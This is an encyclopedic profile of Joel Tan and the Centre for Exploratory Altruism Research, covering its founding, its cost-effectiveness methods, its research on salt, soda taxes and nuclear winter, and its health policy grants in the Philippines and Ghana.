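# Joel Tan and the Centre for Exploratory Altruism Research (CEARCH)

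## From the Singapore civil service to founding CEARCH

Joel Tan is a former Singapore civil servant and policy consultant who founded the Centre for Exploratory Altruism Research (CEARCH) in 2022 and runs it as managing director. CEARCH looks for problems where donations do an unusual amount of good, makes grants to work on them, and advises other donors. Its own grants focus on people in low- and middle-income countries. According to *CEARCH*, a profile on the site of the Asian philanthropy network AVPN, the organization advises both American and European donors aligned with effective altruism and more traditional donors in Asia. Tan's account on the funding platform Manifund gives his full name as Joel Tan Jiong Yang, which distinguishes him from a Singaporean playwright, a lawyer and a software engineer who are also called Joel Tan.

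Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find which ways of helping others do the most good. Some EA research compares charities that work on the same problem, while cause prioritization compares whole problems, such as hypertension or nuclear war, by how much good extra spending on each would do. As a common unit for these comparisons, CEARCH uses the disability-adjusted life year (DALY), which is one year of healthy life lost to illness or early death. In a January 2023 job advertisement, CEARCH equated 1,700 DALYs with 58 lives, or about 29 DALYs per life.

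CEARCH also states its results as multiples of GiveWell, a charity evaluator whose short list of top charities many effective altruists use as a benchmark. A cause at "10x" does an estimated ten times as much good per dollar as one of those charities. In the post that launched the organisation, *Centre for Exploratory Altruism Research (CEARCH)*, Tan (2022) estimated that lobbying for asteroid defence would avert 1,352 DALYs per USD 100,000, or about 2.1x. At that rate, a GiveWell top charity averts about 640 DALYs for the same money, or roughly one healthy year for every USD 155. Such figures are rough, and CEARCH's own are not always consistent. In the job advertisement, CEARCH values its work at 1,700 DALYs per USD 100,000 and calls this around 10x, though at the launch post's rate it would be less than 3x. CEARCH also warns applicants in the advertisement not to take the estimates literally.

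### Before 2022

Little about Tan's earlier career is public. In an early profile on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's main discussion site, Tan listed working as a civil servant and then as a consultant in political, economic and policy research. Tan also wrote "Recovering PPEist who overdosed on meta-ethics". PPE is the combined study of philosophy, politics and economics, and metaethics is the study of what moral claims are and whether they can be true. Tan's forum profiles don't name a ministry, consulting firm or university, or give any dates. The job advertisement describes Tan as a "long-time effective altruist", so Tan was interested in the movement before founding CEARCH.

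Tan has been more forthcoming about what government work was like. In a later forum comment, Tan wrote that civil servants in Singapore, a country famous for technocracy, joke that they signed up for evidence-based policy-making but often do "policy-based evidence-making" instead. Tan added that reform from inside is slow, and that anyone who joins a rich country's civil service to make a difference should expect to be stalled by bureaucracy and by political, budgetary and operational limits that the public may not see. In Tan's account, who proposes a change also matters a great deal, because officials defer to elected politicians in a way they do not defer to peers or juniors, and a new idea from a colleague mostly means more work. Tan thought change was easier to achieve in low- and middle-income countries, whose governments rely heavily on outside organisations to develop and carry out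 policy.

This is one person's half-joking recollection, and weak evidence about how Singapore makes policy. But it helps explain why CEARCH has since put much of its grant effort into outside groups that press governments in poorer countries for health measures.

### Charity Entrepreneurship's idea for a charity

The idea for CEARCH originally came from Charity Entrepreneurship (CE), not from Tan. CE, now called Ambitious Impact (EA Forum, *Ambitious Impact*), researches ideas for new charities, then recruits and trains people to found them. At first it kept to fields where results are fairly easy to measure, mainly global health and animal welfare. For 2021 it added what effective altruists call "meta" charities, which help indirectly by raising money, advising on careers or doing research that others act on.

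To find out which meta charities the movement lacked, Charity Entrepreneurship (CE) interviewed about 40 effective altruists from 16 organisations, along with current and former leaders of local chapters. The interviewees scored nine kinds of project out of five. *What Areas Are the Most Promising to Start New EA Meta Charities* reports that "EA exploration" came first with an average of 3.58, followed by outreach to particular groups at 3.38. The other seven all scored below 2.9. Many interviewees called exploration central to the movement but said that people did it only ad hoc. Many also worried that effective altruists thought the movement had chosen its first causes by much stronger methods than it had. Tan's launch post repeated this complaint almost two years later.

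The score is limited evidence of the need for a cause-search charity, because the interviewees were rating "exploration" as a whole, which also included new career paths and new ways of measuring welfare. They were also insiders judging what their own movement needed. When CE asked them whether new charities should focus on money, ideas or talent, money came first with 34%, while ideas got 26%.

CE nonetheless made "exploratory altruism" one of its three recommendations in the field. The aim was to find a "Cause X", which Charity Entrepreneurship's *Top EA Meta Charity Ideas for the 2021 Incubation Program* describes as a highly impactful area that nobody has yet discovered. Savoie and Agarwalla (2021), in *Why EA meta, and the top 3 charity ideas in the space*, argued that the movement was young, had left many areas unexamined, and had no organisation working full time on making the case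 for new ones. They wanted a team of two founders with at least one good writer and one good researcher, and they wanted both founders to have a strong background in epistemology, the theory of knowledge.

Readers of the post raised problems that the project would later face in practice. One feared that the community would not act on the new charity's findings, since many earlier proposals had led to no further research or action. The same reader also worried that people with good reasons to support a cause would stop doing so if the charity rejected it. Another asked whether Open Philanthropy, a large funder close to the movement, already did this work, and was told that it had researched potential causes in its early years but now mainly made grants. In its replies under Savoie and Agarwalla's post, CE envisioned about four months of full-time research on each cause and enough work in the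 field for five or more people.

### The 2022 programme

Charity Entrepreneurship (CE) included exploratory altruism on its list again for 2022, along with road traffic safety, aid quality, tobacco taxation and family planning after childbirth. Its programme for would-be founders ran from 27 June to 19 August, online except for one week in London, and CE covered the costs. Preparation began in May with a handbook, weekly video meetings and a test. According to CE's schedule, participants spent the first five weeks working in changing pairs on practical projects, which CE's staff scored and participants used to choose an idea and a co-founder. In the last three weeks, each team wrote a funding proposal and competed for a seed grant. Mentoring calls continued for up to a year afterwards.

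Nine people graduated, according to Charity Entrepreneurship's *Presenting*, the announcement of that year's results. Eight of them started charities, and CE hired the ninth as a research analyst. Besides CEARCH, the new organisations were the Center for Effective Aid Policy, the Maternal Health Initiative, Kaya Guides, which offers guided self-help for depression over WhatsApp, and Vida Plena, which treats depression in Ecuador through group therapy. Each of those four had two co-founders. Tan founded CEARCH alone, and it received the smallest of the five grants, USD 100,000 out of a total of USD 732,000.

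CEARCH had large plans for an organisation of its size. By the end of its first year, it aimed to identify 1,000 causes, narrow them down to one at 10x or better, and obtain informal agreements from three major EA organisations to use its research. When Charity Entrepreneurship posted the announcement on the EA Forum, a reader asked why anyone should expect a newcomer to find a thousand causes that Open Philanthropy and the research group Rethink Priorities could not, and whether it would be better to join one of those. Someone conceded in reply that the list would include causes others had already studied, but argued that new groups weigh evidence differently and start from different assumptions, so a systematic search at less depth per cause might find what the bigger groups miss. That is a reasonable argument for having several research groups, though it gives no reason to expect any particular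 one to succeed.

### The launch post and its critics

Tan introduced CEARCH (pronounced "search") on the EA Forum on 18 October 2022. He argued that effective altruism's three big causes, global health, animal welfare and AI risk, owed their place to "historical happenstance" rather than systematic research. His examples were the philosopher Peter Singer's strong support for animal rights and the influence of the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford, on the early movement there. Research since then, he wrote, had rarely tried to list as many causes as possible and evaluate them all by the same process, so effective altruists might be spending scarce money and talent on the wrong problems. CEARCH would search comprehensively, give every cause a short first study and the promising ones longer second and third rounds, and publish its reasoning. Tan hoped it would find one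 Cause X every three years.

A commenter, calebp, thought the historical claim was probably wrong. Well-known effective altruists, including Toby Ord, had moved from global health to longtermism, the view that the far future should weigh heavily in present decisions. Organisations had also changed course, as when GiveWell's search for new areas grew into Open Philanthropy. Looking for Cause X had been part of the movement from the start, and many committed members had done some cause prioritization themselves. The commenter suggested that perhaps nobody had found anything better because, on some worldview, the existing causes were already very good.

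These examples show that people were willing to change their minds, but most were moves between causes already on the movement's short list. This is consistent with Tan's complaint that nobody had searched widely.

MichaelStJules, another commenter, made a stronger argument, that the main causes would be easy to find regardless of historical accident. A donor who wants to help people and insists on randomised trials will choose GiveWell's charities, because rich countries have already paid for the cheap remedies at home. A donor who wants feedback on results but doesn't require trials will prefer policy work and research and development, or campaigns for farmed animals if animals count for enough. A donor willing to bet nearly everything on a tiny change in the odds of extinction, with almost no feedback, will choose catastrophic risks, especially AI, which many in the movement consider the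 most likely and most neglected of them. On this account, each big cause is roughly the best option available for a particular set of values and standard of evidence.

Tan did not take up this argument in the thread, though CEARCH's later work is consistent with it, since the health policies CEARCH came to favour belong to the middle group. In replying to calebp, Tan instead argued from method rather than history. Tan wrote that a thousand causes evaluated by a thousand people yield less usable information than a thousand evaluated by one organisation with one method, because a cause can look better or worse depending on the researcher's approach. This is the better argument for CEARCH, and it holds even if the movement's founders happened to choose well.

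Tan immediately conceded that the three-year target was "fairly arbitrary", a stretch goal to push the organisation, but offered a reason to think that a Cause X might exist. Estimates for global health measures from the Disease Control Priorities project differ in cost-effectiveness by a factor of about 10,000. If measures in fields such as violent conflict or political reform vary as much, something a thousand or even ten thousand times better than GiveWell's charities could exist, though Tan added that it was very hard to say. The inference is shaky because a wide gap between the worst and best options does not establish how far the best lies above GiveWell's picks, which already come from near the top.

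Aidan Alexander, a third commenter, asked how to separate one cause from another, given that fungal disease, nuclear war and asteroids all matter mainly because they threaten people's health. Tan agreed that the lines were fairly arbitrary. Narrow causes are easier to research, but they lengthen the list and can make it easy to miss solutions that address several causes at once, such as a vaccine against fungal infections in general. A target of 1,000 causes therefore depends a good deal on how narrowly each cause is defined.

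David Mears raised the most practical objection. He had expected the first round of study to take far less than the planned week per cause, and pointed out that at that pace, getting through 1,000 causes in a year would take 20 researchers, while CEARCH had one. Tan had first thought that a day or less might be enough, but found that this was too little time to read the research, build and check a cost-effectiveness model, and write a report. Even a week left no time to consult experts, and Open Philanthropy took a couple of weeks over its own shallow studies. The obvious remedy was to hire more researchers, as far as CEARCH's funding and the movement's supply of researchers allowed.

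Tan told calebp that the main remaining uncertainty was whether such a broad search was feasible, and mentioned an alternative that would take less work. Giving What We Can, which promotes pledges to give to effective charities, was planning to evaluate the evaluators. Anyone who knew how optimistic each research group tended to be could mark down its estimates and compare causes across groups, without one organisation having to study every cause again.

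## How CEARCH chooses and compares causes

CEARCH begins its search with its *Longlist of Causes*, which had about 400 entries on global health and development, longtermism and "meta" work when it came out in June 2023. CEARCH later extended it to 650, according to Charity Entrepreneurship's profile *Centre for Exploratory Altruism Research*. To build the list, Tan's team started from one by the researcher Nuño Sempere and surveyed people and organisations inside and outside effective altruism. They also used databases on disease and on happiness to work backwards from good and bad outcomes to their causes.

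Some entries overlap. For instance, air pollution as a whole and soot inside the home are listed separately. CEARCH attributed the overlap partly to a lack of time, but also saw some use in listing narrow causes alongside broad ones, since this can help identify cheap remedies that work only in particular places.

In July 2023 CEARCH held a public contest, offering USD 300 for the best new cause and USD 700 for the best new way of finding causes. In *CEARCH's Cause Exploration Contest*, Tan and Pinsent (2023) gave the prize for best new cause to Nick Laing of OneDay Health, who suggested persuading people in sub-Saharan Africa to soak beans before cooking them, which saves fuel. They were unsure why people didn't already do this. Jeroen De Ryck won the other prize for proposing to look for measures that help a little with many problems, even if they aren't the best solution to any one of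 them, such as cycling, which reduces noise, pollution and inactivity.

Sam Hilton, who received an honourable mention, proposed corporate campaigns against slavery in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Hilton reported a 30-second calculation that came to USD 3 per DALY, or roughly 50x. Very early estimates often look this good, and CEARCH tries to allow for that in its procedure.

### Three rounds and a threshold

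CEARCH first spends one week on shallow research into a cause, using only reading. If the cause looks at least 10x, CEARCH does a two-week intermediate round that includes expert interviews. If it still looks at least 10x, CEARCH does a four-week deep round and may also commission surveys and models.

The threshold is high because estimates tend to fall as research continues. One reason is the optimizer's curse. When many causes are scored with some random error, the highest scores mostly go to causes whose errors were favourable, and those scores drop as more research removes the errors. A cause that looks like 3x after a week will therefore probably end up no better than a GiveWell top charity, so CEARCH would rather move on to the next one.

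CEARCH scored coronary heart disease, obesity and noise at work at 20x or 30x in shallow studies, which passed the threshold, but it has published no further research on any of them. It has also studied only about 20 causes, or 3% of the longer list. Those related to catastrophic risks include nuclear war, asteroids, pandemics and the food supply after a global disaster. Tan promised a comprehensive comparison at the launch, but CEARCH has so far compared only the causes his team picked, and a better one could easily be among the rest.

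### Marginal expected value

In each round, CEARCH estimates a cause's marginal expected value (MEV), the good that one more unit of money would do:

MEV = t × Σ(p × m × s × c)

The symbol Σ means that CEARCH works out the product in brackets for every benefit and cost of solving the problem, then adds them up, with costs as negative numbers. For each benefit or cost:

- p is the probability that it occurs.
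- m is its moral weight, or how much it matters to each person.
- s is its scale, the number of people who gain or lose at any one time.
- c is its persistence, or how long it lasts.

The sum is the value of solving the whole problem. Tractability, t, is the share of the problem that one more unit of money would solve.

Effective altruists usually judge a cause by its importance, tractability and neglectedness. In CEARCH's formula, the sum measures importance and t measures tractability. Neglectedness has no letter of its own because it affects both c and t. If other people are already working on a problem, it may soon disappear anyway, which lowers c. They may also have taken the cheapest opportunities, which lowers t. CEARCH sees c as one advantage over the usual test because it also covers problems that shrink by themselves, as some diseases do when economic growth brings better sanitation.

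### The first three results

Tan chose the first three causes out of interest, not because they looked especially promising. CEARCH estimated that USD 100,000 would avert 248 DALYs if spent on lobbying for nuclear disarmament (0.39x), 1,104 on developing vaccines against fungal infections (1.7x), and 1,352 on asteroid defence (2.1x). Tan had expected fungal disease to rank first, because the harm is certain and there are workable remedies, and nuclear war second. He had expected asteroids to rank last, because a strike is extremely unlikely and NASA was already testing how to deflect one.

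Tan took this upset as modest evidence against choosing causes by intuition. Even that may be too strong, because the top two results differ by only about a fifth. Further research later cut CEARCH's estimate for hypertension to an eighth of its first value, and a change that large could easily reverse their order.

The nuclear result also depended on which solution CEARCH studied. Disarmament weakens deterrence, so CEARCH subtracted the extra deaths it expected from conventional wars. In February 2023, it studied limits on nuclear arsenals instead and estimated 3.3 million DALYs per USD 100,000, or about 5,000x. This is by far its highest figure, but it comes from a shallow study that CEARCH has not followed with a deeper one. The two nuclear estimates differ by a factor of more than 13,000, so the multiples rank particular solutions rather than whole causes. A cause can score badly because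 a researcher with only one week chose a weak solution.

### Hypertension

Hypertension, or high blood pressure, was the first cause to get through all three rounds. It leads to heart disease and strokes, and people can lower it by eating less sodium, which they get mostly from salt. In *Shallow Report on Hypertension*, Tan (2022) proposed lobbying governments to tax sodium in food.

To apply the formula to hypertension, Tan estimated its total future harm at 12.8 billion DALYs, counting both illness and economic loss. He gave a campaign in one country a 13% chance of success. The tax would cut sodium intake by 67 mg per person per day, which would reduce hypertension there by about 3%, and an average country has 1/193 of the world's problem. Multiplying 13%, 3% and 1/193 shows that a campaign would solve about 0.00002 of the problem in expectation. A campaign costs USD 137,000, so USD 100,000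 would solve about 0.000015 of the problem, which is about 191,000 DALYs, or 300x.

Much of this depends on how Tan valued government money. By the report's figures, introducing the tax would cost an average-sized country close to USD 40 million, or about USD 5 million after allowing for the 13% chance that it happens. Tan counted this as only USD 14,000, arguing that governments would otherwise spend the money on things that do far less good than GiveWell's charities. Tan wrote that without this discount, the idea would be closer to 10x.

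Tan warned that more research might cut the estimate by a factor of 10 or 100, and readers soon suggested where it might be too high. One of them, bruce, asked whether Tan had allowed for governments adopting salt policies anyway, and doubted that two people could finish a campaign in a year. Another, Marshall, doubted that such a small cut in sodium would have a meaningful effect on blood pressure. Asked about salt substitutes, Tan said he thought a tax would be more cost-effective, but admitted that the quick choice of a solution was the weakest part of the shallow process.

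By April 2023 CEARCH had reduced the estimate to 80x, partly by fixing both problems bruce had raised. It allowed three years for each campaign, which was possibly the biggest reason for the fall, and gave campaigns credit only for making policies happen sooner. It also cut the chance of success to 3%. Two other changes raised the estimate. CEARCH expected a larger future disease burden and added four more policies to the tax.

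In *Deep Report on Hypertension*, Tan (2023) kept all five policies. Requiring manufacturers to use less salt would cut sodium intake by 226 mg per person per day, a tax by 77 mg, labels on the front of packets by 53 mg, public education by 35 mg, and healthier menus in places such as schools and hospitals by 23 mg. Only 4% of countries have such policies, and Tan estimated that any other country has a 1% chance per year of adopting them without a campaign.

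| Round | Policies | Chance of success | DALYs averted per USD 100,000 | GiveWell multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow, November 2022 | Sodium tax | 13% | 190,927 | 300x |
| Intermediate, April 2023 | Tax and four others | 3% | 49,419 | 80x |
| Deep, August 2023 (as revised) | Tax and four others | 9% | 23,168 | 30x |

For the deep round, Tan commissioned a model from an epidemiologist. After discounts for weak evidence, the model gave a 0.1% fall in the hypertension burden for every 100 mg less sodium a day, while the shallow study's assumptions had implied 4.6%, so Marshall's worry was justified. The total estimate fell much less because other parts of it rose. The five policies together remove about six times as much sodium as the tax alone, and in an October 2023 revision CEARCH also added around 300% for working in the most promising countries rather than average ones. Since these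 parts have changed so much, the estimate could easily change again.

Charity Entrepreneurship later recommended salt reduction to would-be founders on its 2024 programme. In *Advocacy for salt intake reduction*, Fairless (2024) proposed a charity that would press governments and food companies to set sodium limits and change the recipes of salty foods. Fairless thanked Tan for extensive support and built on CEARCH's research, so the recommendation is not independent confirmation of CEARCH's findings.

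GiveWell's *Dietary Salt Modification for Reducing Cardiovascular Risk*, from July 2025, is a better check. GiveWell estimated that a salt programme in China and India would cost about 8 cents per person per year and do 14 times as much good as giving people cash, above its funding bar of 10 times. Tan described the result as about 5x GiveWell's top charities, which fits GiveWell's estimate of USD 855 per death averted but not its comparison with cash. On either measure, GiveWell's preliminary estimate supports salt as a cause but is far below 30x. It covers a programme in two countries, not lobbying in general.

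### Soda taxes and food after a disaster

In *Deep Report on Diabetes*, Tan used much the same approach for taxes on sugary drinks. He expected a 20% tax to cut consumption by 12%. Since ending consumption would prevent only 3% of diabetes, a successful tax would prevent less than 0.4% of it. Tan still estimated 40,422 DALYs per USD 100,000, or about 50x, with a 9% chance of success. In an earlier version, adding heart disease tripled the benefit, and choosing the most promising countries multiplied it by seven.

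Tan wrote in 2025 that estimates of the harm done by sugary drinks had changed wildly between editions of the Global Burden of Disease study, for reasons CEARCH could not work out. He thought this was GiveWell's main worry about soda taxes. CEARCH went ahead because Tan saw no sign that the estimates were too high overall.

CEARCH's third recommendation deals with nuclear or volcanic winter, when soot or ash in the atmosphere would block sunlight and ruin harvests. CEARCH first considered a pilot study of a food that could still be produced in those conditions. The *Intermediate Report on Abrupt Sunlight Reduction Scenarios* estimated this at 14x, but with a 53% chance that it would do less good than a GiveWell top charity. The average was high because of a small chance of a very large benefit. A commenter on the report got about 2.5x by combining its three estimates of the probability of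 nuclear winter in a way that gives less weight to the highest.

In the deep round, Pinsent's *Resilience to Nuclear & Volcanic Winter* (2024) recommended a different solution, which was to lobby a few key countries to plan for distributing food, keeping trade open and adapting their farming. A campaign costing about USD 1 million would avert 6,000 deaths in expectation, or 24,000 DALYs per USD 100,000, about 30x. Some readers objected that the paper undervalued research by treating it as little more than pilot schemes, even though much of the paper's analysis relied on earlier studies of how food production and trade would respond.

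### Comparing the results with GiveWell's

In May 2025 Tan estimated from an internal comparison of methods that CEARCH's multiples may be up to three times too high, because GiveWell is stricter about each step and applies more discounts. A cause at 10x may be closer to 3x, and salt policy at 30x closer to 10x. This gave Tan another reason for the 10x threshold, since a cause that passes should still beat GiveWell's charities after the correction. The correction doesn't account for the chance that a particular model is wrong, and the history of the hypertension estimate suggests that this is at least as large a problem.

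Most of the expected benefit also lies well in the future. Vasco Grilo, a frequent commenter on CEARCH's work, calculated that only about 4% of the value of campaigning for soda taxes would come in the first ten years. Grilo asked Tan whether CEARCH had allowed for advanced AI, which might transform the economy within decades. Tan replied that CEARCH discounts for global catastrophes in general, but he was sceptical that AI would kill everyone or cause extremely fast growth. If incomes did soar, he expected people to suffer more from diseases of affluence, which would make prevention more valuable. He did not discuss whether AI might also produce much better treatments, which would make prevention less valuable.

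### Freedom of choice

CEARCH counts the loss of choice from taxes and regulations as a harm. For *CEARCH Moral Weights Survey*, Tan (2023) asked forum readers how bad it would be to lose salty food or sugary drinks. He concluded that the loss of freedom reduces the benefit of salt policies by 8% and that of a soda tax by 0.4%.

The soda figure came from only 16 people, and CEARCH had to correct it. A reader named Daniel pointed out that CEARCH had compared the loss of freedom with the entire burden of diabetes, instead of the small part that a tax would prevent. Tan agreed that this was almost certainly a mistake. Using the report's own figures, Daniel also calculated that a worldwide ban on sugary drinks would do more harm than good, because the lost freedom would amount to 0.001 DALYs per person a year, while the ban would prevent only 0.0006 DALYs from diabetes.

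Tan answered that this left out heart disease and economic gains, and that a tax takes away much less freedom than a ban. Since Tan expected heart disease to triple the benefit, adding it would raise the saving in Daniel's comparison to about 0.0018 DALYs. The ban would then do more good than harm, but the lost freedom would still cancel more than half of the benefit. Tan reached 0.4% by assuming that freedom falls very slowly as people buy less. Another reader noted that, on this assumption, somebody who gave up 90% of their sugary drinks would keep about 80% of their freedom to drink them. Tan had little evidence for the assumption, so the lost freedom could cancel much more than 0.4% of the benefit.

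In 2026 Kristof, a forum author who writes about reducing the harms of tobacco, made a broader criticism of the salt research. CEARCH had surveyed effective altruists and then discounted the value they put on freedom, because highly educated people tend to be more libertarian. Kristof called this circular, since it treated a strong concern for freedom as a reason to give that concern less weight. Tan replied that CEARCH needed to know how much an average person values freedom, and had to correct for an unusual sample. Kristof accepted this and changed the post.

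Tan's correction is sound in principle, but its direction is less certain than he suggested. Daniel had earlier found a poll in which Republicans opposed soda taxes more than Democrats did. Most American effective altruists are Democrats, so they may mind such taxes less than the average person.

Kristof still thought analysts easily undervalue pleasures they don't share, and should show that gentler measures won't work before recommending coercive ones. Tan agreed that coercion needs a strong justification but thought saving lives provides one. He saw no reason to rank freedom above life and health, and argued that people in poorer countries care more about their families' health and about escaping poverty. Tan also pointed out that people don't notice when manufacturers reduce salt gradually. This is a good defence of the rules on manufacturers, which account for more than half of the expected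 cut in sodium, but it doesn't justify taxes, which work by making people notice the price.

### Comparisons with animals

Animal welfare is missing from the longlist. CEARCH said it lacked good moral weights, the numbers needed to compare an animal's suffering with a person's, but that this did not make animals unimportant.

The question also affects CEARCH's work on human health, because most people saved by a charity will go on to eat meat. In January 2023 Tan made a rough calculation using moral weights from Rethink Priorities. He estimated that each extra week of healthy human life causes about six days of chicken suffering, which he treated as equivalent to about two days of human suffering. He thought the extra life was worth this harm, but admitted that motivated reasoning probably affected his criticism of the weights. CEARCH later studied the problem in more detail and tried to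 account for wild animals and its own bias. It again concluded that saving lives does more good than harm, though the net benefit is smaller than it would be if people ate no meat.

CEARCH has not published these comparisons. Tan said in 2025 that they relied too heavily on subjective judgement to be useful to others, and that answering comments on them would take too much time away from research on effective giving and advising donors. He planned to review the question again, perhaps in early 2026. Tan's reasons are understandable for a small team, but CEARCH promised at its launch to publish its reasoning. Without the comparisons, outsiders cannot check a judgement that affects all its work on saving lives.

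## Staff, funding and health policy grants

CEARCH has always had a tiny staff. When it launched in October 2022, Tan was its only staff member and hoped to hire researchers soon. In January 2023 CEARCH advertised for one researcher to study causes, persuade other organisations to use the findings and help with planning and administration. The job was remote, with flexible hours. Applicants filled in a short form, then had an interview of up to half an hour and a work test of about four days. CEARCH told them not to worry that someone equally good would take the job if they didn't, saying that good researchers were hard to find.

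Stan Pinsent, a former teacher in London, became CEARCH's director of research and wrote its reports on nuclear and volcanic winter and on mental health. Charity Entrepreneurship listed a team of two in its profile of CEARCH in the second half of 2023, and again in a later version. CEARCH hired outsiders for specialist work. In April 2023, for instance, Tan advertised a paid consulting project for health economists and epidemiologists. The team's current size is unclear. AVPN lists only Tan, but such profiles may name just the main contact.

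### Paying for the work

CEARCH started with a seed grant of USD 100,000. Charity Entrepreneurship put the total raised at USD 130,000 in its profile of CEARCH from the second half of 2023, and at USD 262,000 in a later version. The later version probably dates from 2024 or after, because it also covers commissioned reports and twice-yearly grant rounds. If both totals include the seed grant, CEARCH raised only about USD 30,000 from anyone else in roughly its first year. It is unclear whether the larger total includes money that CEARCH was meant to pass on to other charities.

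CEARCH receives donations through Players Philanthropy Fund, a fiscal sponsor in Maryland. Fiscal sponsors are registered charities that handle money for projects without their own tax-exempt status. Players Philanthropy Fund describes its main clients as professional athletes, celebrities and other philanthropists. Fiscal Sponsor Directory's *Players Philanthropy Fund* lists 600 sponsored projects and a standard fee of 6% of the money each one receives. CEARCH must be a very small part of this business, since the sponsor's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2024 reports USD 69 million in contributions.

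Donors to CEARCH's grant fund used to have to email Tan first. In 2025, Vasco Grilo pointed out that this would put off small donors, and Tan added a direct link, which costs donors another 1–3% in fees. Grilo then recommended the fund, arguing that saving human lives expands farmland and so reduces the number of wild animals, whose lives he suspects are bad on balance.

### Commissioned research on mental health

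CEARCH also does research on commission. In January 2024, Pinsent published a report on mental health for the Flourishing Minds Fund, a funder in that field, after reviewing the literature and consulting more than a dozen experts. CEARCH concluded that the cost of treating each person usually matters most, which favours work in poor countries. It thought group therapy led by people without specialist training was promising there, but the size of the benefit was uncertain because there were few data on how long it lasts or how much the therapy helps patients' families.

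Pinsent considered psychotherapy a fairly safe choice that would probably do less good per dollar than the best malaria programmes. Some policies, such as bans on especially deadly means of suicide, might do better, but his estimates for policies were more uncertain because nobody knows how likely a campaign is to succeed. Most of the inputs to his calculations were subjective.

The report also exposed a weakness in the DALY, the unit CEARCH uses everywhere else. The researchers who compile DALYs set each illness's weight by asking the general public how bad it is, and many of those people have never had the illness. Pinsent used ratings from people with depression to estimate that it is about 20% worse than its DALY weight implies. DALYs also cap how bad a state can be, so they may understate extreme suffering.

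CEARCH has influenced far more money in mental health than in the salt and soda policies it rates highly. In 2025 Tan wrote that it was moving about USD 100,000 a year to those policies and had helped a mental health partner, which he did not name, move ten times as much. By CEARCH's estimates, a dollar for therapy probably does much less good than a dollar for salt policy. But if the partner gives only to mental health, CEARCH's contribution is the difference in impact between the projects it recommended and those the partner would otherwise have chosen. That difference could be large, but Tan gave no estimate.

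### Salt reduction in the Philippines

Groups that work on salt told CEARCH in interviews that they lacked money more than staff. Charities have an incentive to say this, but CEARCH also found academic studies that reported the same shortage. CEARCH could help by regranting (passing on money that another funder had entrusted to it) and by advising larger funders.

The first money came from the blog Astral Codex Ten (ACX), which runs a grants programme and gave Tan USD 100,000 to regrant. This was probably in early 2024, when ACX announced its second group of grants, according to its *ACX Grants 1-3 Year Updates*. On the funding platform Manifund, CEARCH said it had found small organisations able to use USD 100,000 to 300,000 each, and was 90% confident that the ACX money would go to them. Its main doubt was whether other funders might make the money unnecessary. Tan also invited the public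 to contribute, and Manifund's records show further donations of USD 12.

Tan gave USD 100,000 to a charity in the Philippines and later reported a grant of USD 150,000 there. The second figure probably includes the first, since in 2025 he reported the same total for all of CEARCH's salt grants. These grants fund work to persuade governments to make manufacturers use less sodium, and to help governments implement the rules. Tan expects such rules to cut sodium the most and thinks they are easier to pass than a tax. He compared them to climate policy, where people prefer limits on emissions to taxes even when the effects are identical.

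A forum reader, Mart, suggested replacing some of the sodium in table salt with potassium, which lowers blood pressure. Tan liked the idea but was concerned about the price, which one of CEARCH's experts thought might be double that of ordinary salt. He said CEARCH would ask its partners to raise it with governments as an option.

In his latest update on the Philippine grant, Tan reported progress, with legislation pending. He did not name the charity, though he has separately recommended ImagineLaw, a Philippine group that campaigns for healthier food. According to ImagineLaw's *New Policy Champions for Healthy Food Environment Bills*, the group brought together officials from the health department, the food regulator and other agencies to work on a national plan to reduce sodium in food. The health department also presented sodium reduction as one of its legislative priorities.

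The government's interest makes a law more likely but also makes it harder to tell how much the grant achieved. CEARCH normally gives a campaign credit only for making a policy happen sooner. If the Philippines passes a law, CEARCH will have to estimate when the country would have passed it without the grant.

If the bill fails, that won't be strong evidence against CEARCH's research either. CEARCH gives a typical salt campaign a 9% chance of success, so it expects most to fail. If ten independent campaigns each had that chance, there would be a 61% chance of at least one success. CEARCH would need to fund many more campaigns before anyone could check the 9% estimate against its record.

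### Enforcing Ghana's soda tax

CEARCH's other health policy grant was USD 63,000 to an organisation in Ghana that helps enforce the country's tax on sugary drinks. The grant pays for technical help to improve enforcement and get more businesses to comply. According to IDRC's *Taxation of sugar-sweetened beverages a win-win for Ghana’s public health strategy*, parliament passed the tax on 31 March 2023, after a campaign by a coalition of public health groups, and the president signed it three days later.

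Tan and five other donors pooled their own money for this grant. He gave it as an example of why small donors might prefer to go through CEARCH. Resolve to Save Lives, a large health charity he also recommends, works on several problems, and a small donor cannot restrict a gift to its salt work. CEARCH can combine small gifts into a grant for one project.

CEARCH's estimate of about 50x for soda taxes does not apply directly to Ghana, because it is for a campaign with a 9% chance of winning a new tax and Ghana already has one. This grant therefore avoids the biggest risk in CEARCH's model, but it can improve health only to the extent that businesses were avoiding the tax and better enforcement raises the price of their drinks. Tan has not reported any results, and he mentions only the Philippines in his latest update.

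### Advice to larger funders

Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs who have promised to give away part of their wealth, was considering a grant of several million dollars for salt policy work. It commissioned CEARCH to evaluate two large international organisations, and in particular to estimate how often campaigns like theirs succeed when the policy would not have happened anyway. CEARCH's estimate was about 10%. It recommended funding, particularly for Resolve to Save Lives, whose work against trans fats Founders Pledge already supported.

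Tan has not said whether Founders Pledge made the grant. He wrote in a Manifund update that CEARCH was advising funders considering grants of USD 2–4 million for salt policy and soda taxes. His later figure of about USD 100,000 a year, from 2025, suggests that this advice had not yet led to a grant of that size.

GiveWell later gave USD 700,000 to Resolve to Save Lives for salt reduction in China. Tan was delighted and noted that CEARCH had recommended the same charity for its work in South and Southeast Asia. But GiveWell did its own research on salt, and Tan did not claim that CEARCH's advice had led to the grant. The grant is at most evidence that GiveWell, a larger and stricter evaluator, also thought the charity worth trying.

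Tan blames the slow progress mainly on risk. Many donors are not comfortable funding health policy campaigns, because most are likely to fail and the case for funding them depends on a few large successes. When Grilo asked why Open Philanthropy's public health policy team did not work on diabetes and hypertension, Tan replied that the team had little time to work on anything beyond lead and air pollution. He added that its staff also have to respect their main donor's preferences and tolerance for risk.

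This explains why donors might hesitate even if they accept CEARCH's figures. They may also doubt the figures, given how much CEARCH's estimate for salt policy has changed.

### How much good CEARCH does

CEARCH and Charity Entrepreneurship have published several estimates of CEARCH's value. Some are for the organisation itself and others for the projects it funds.

| Estimate | Made by | What it values |
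|---|---|---|
| Around 10x GiveWell, January 2023 | CEARCH | Spending on CEARCH |
| Around 8x "top EA causes", January 2023 | Charity Entrepreneurship | Spending on CEARCH |
| Possibly 60x GiveWell, second half of 2023 | CEARCH | Spending on CEARCH |
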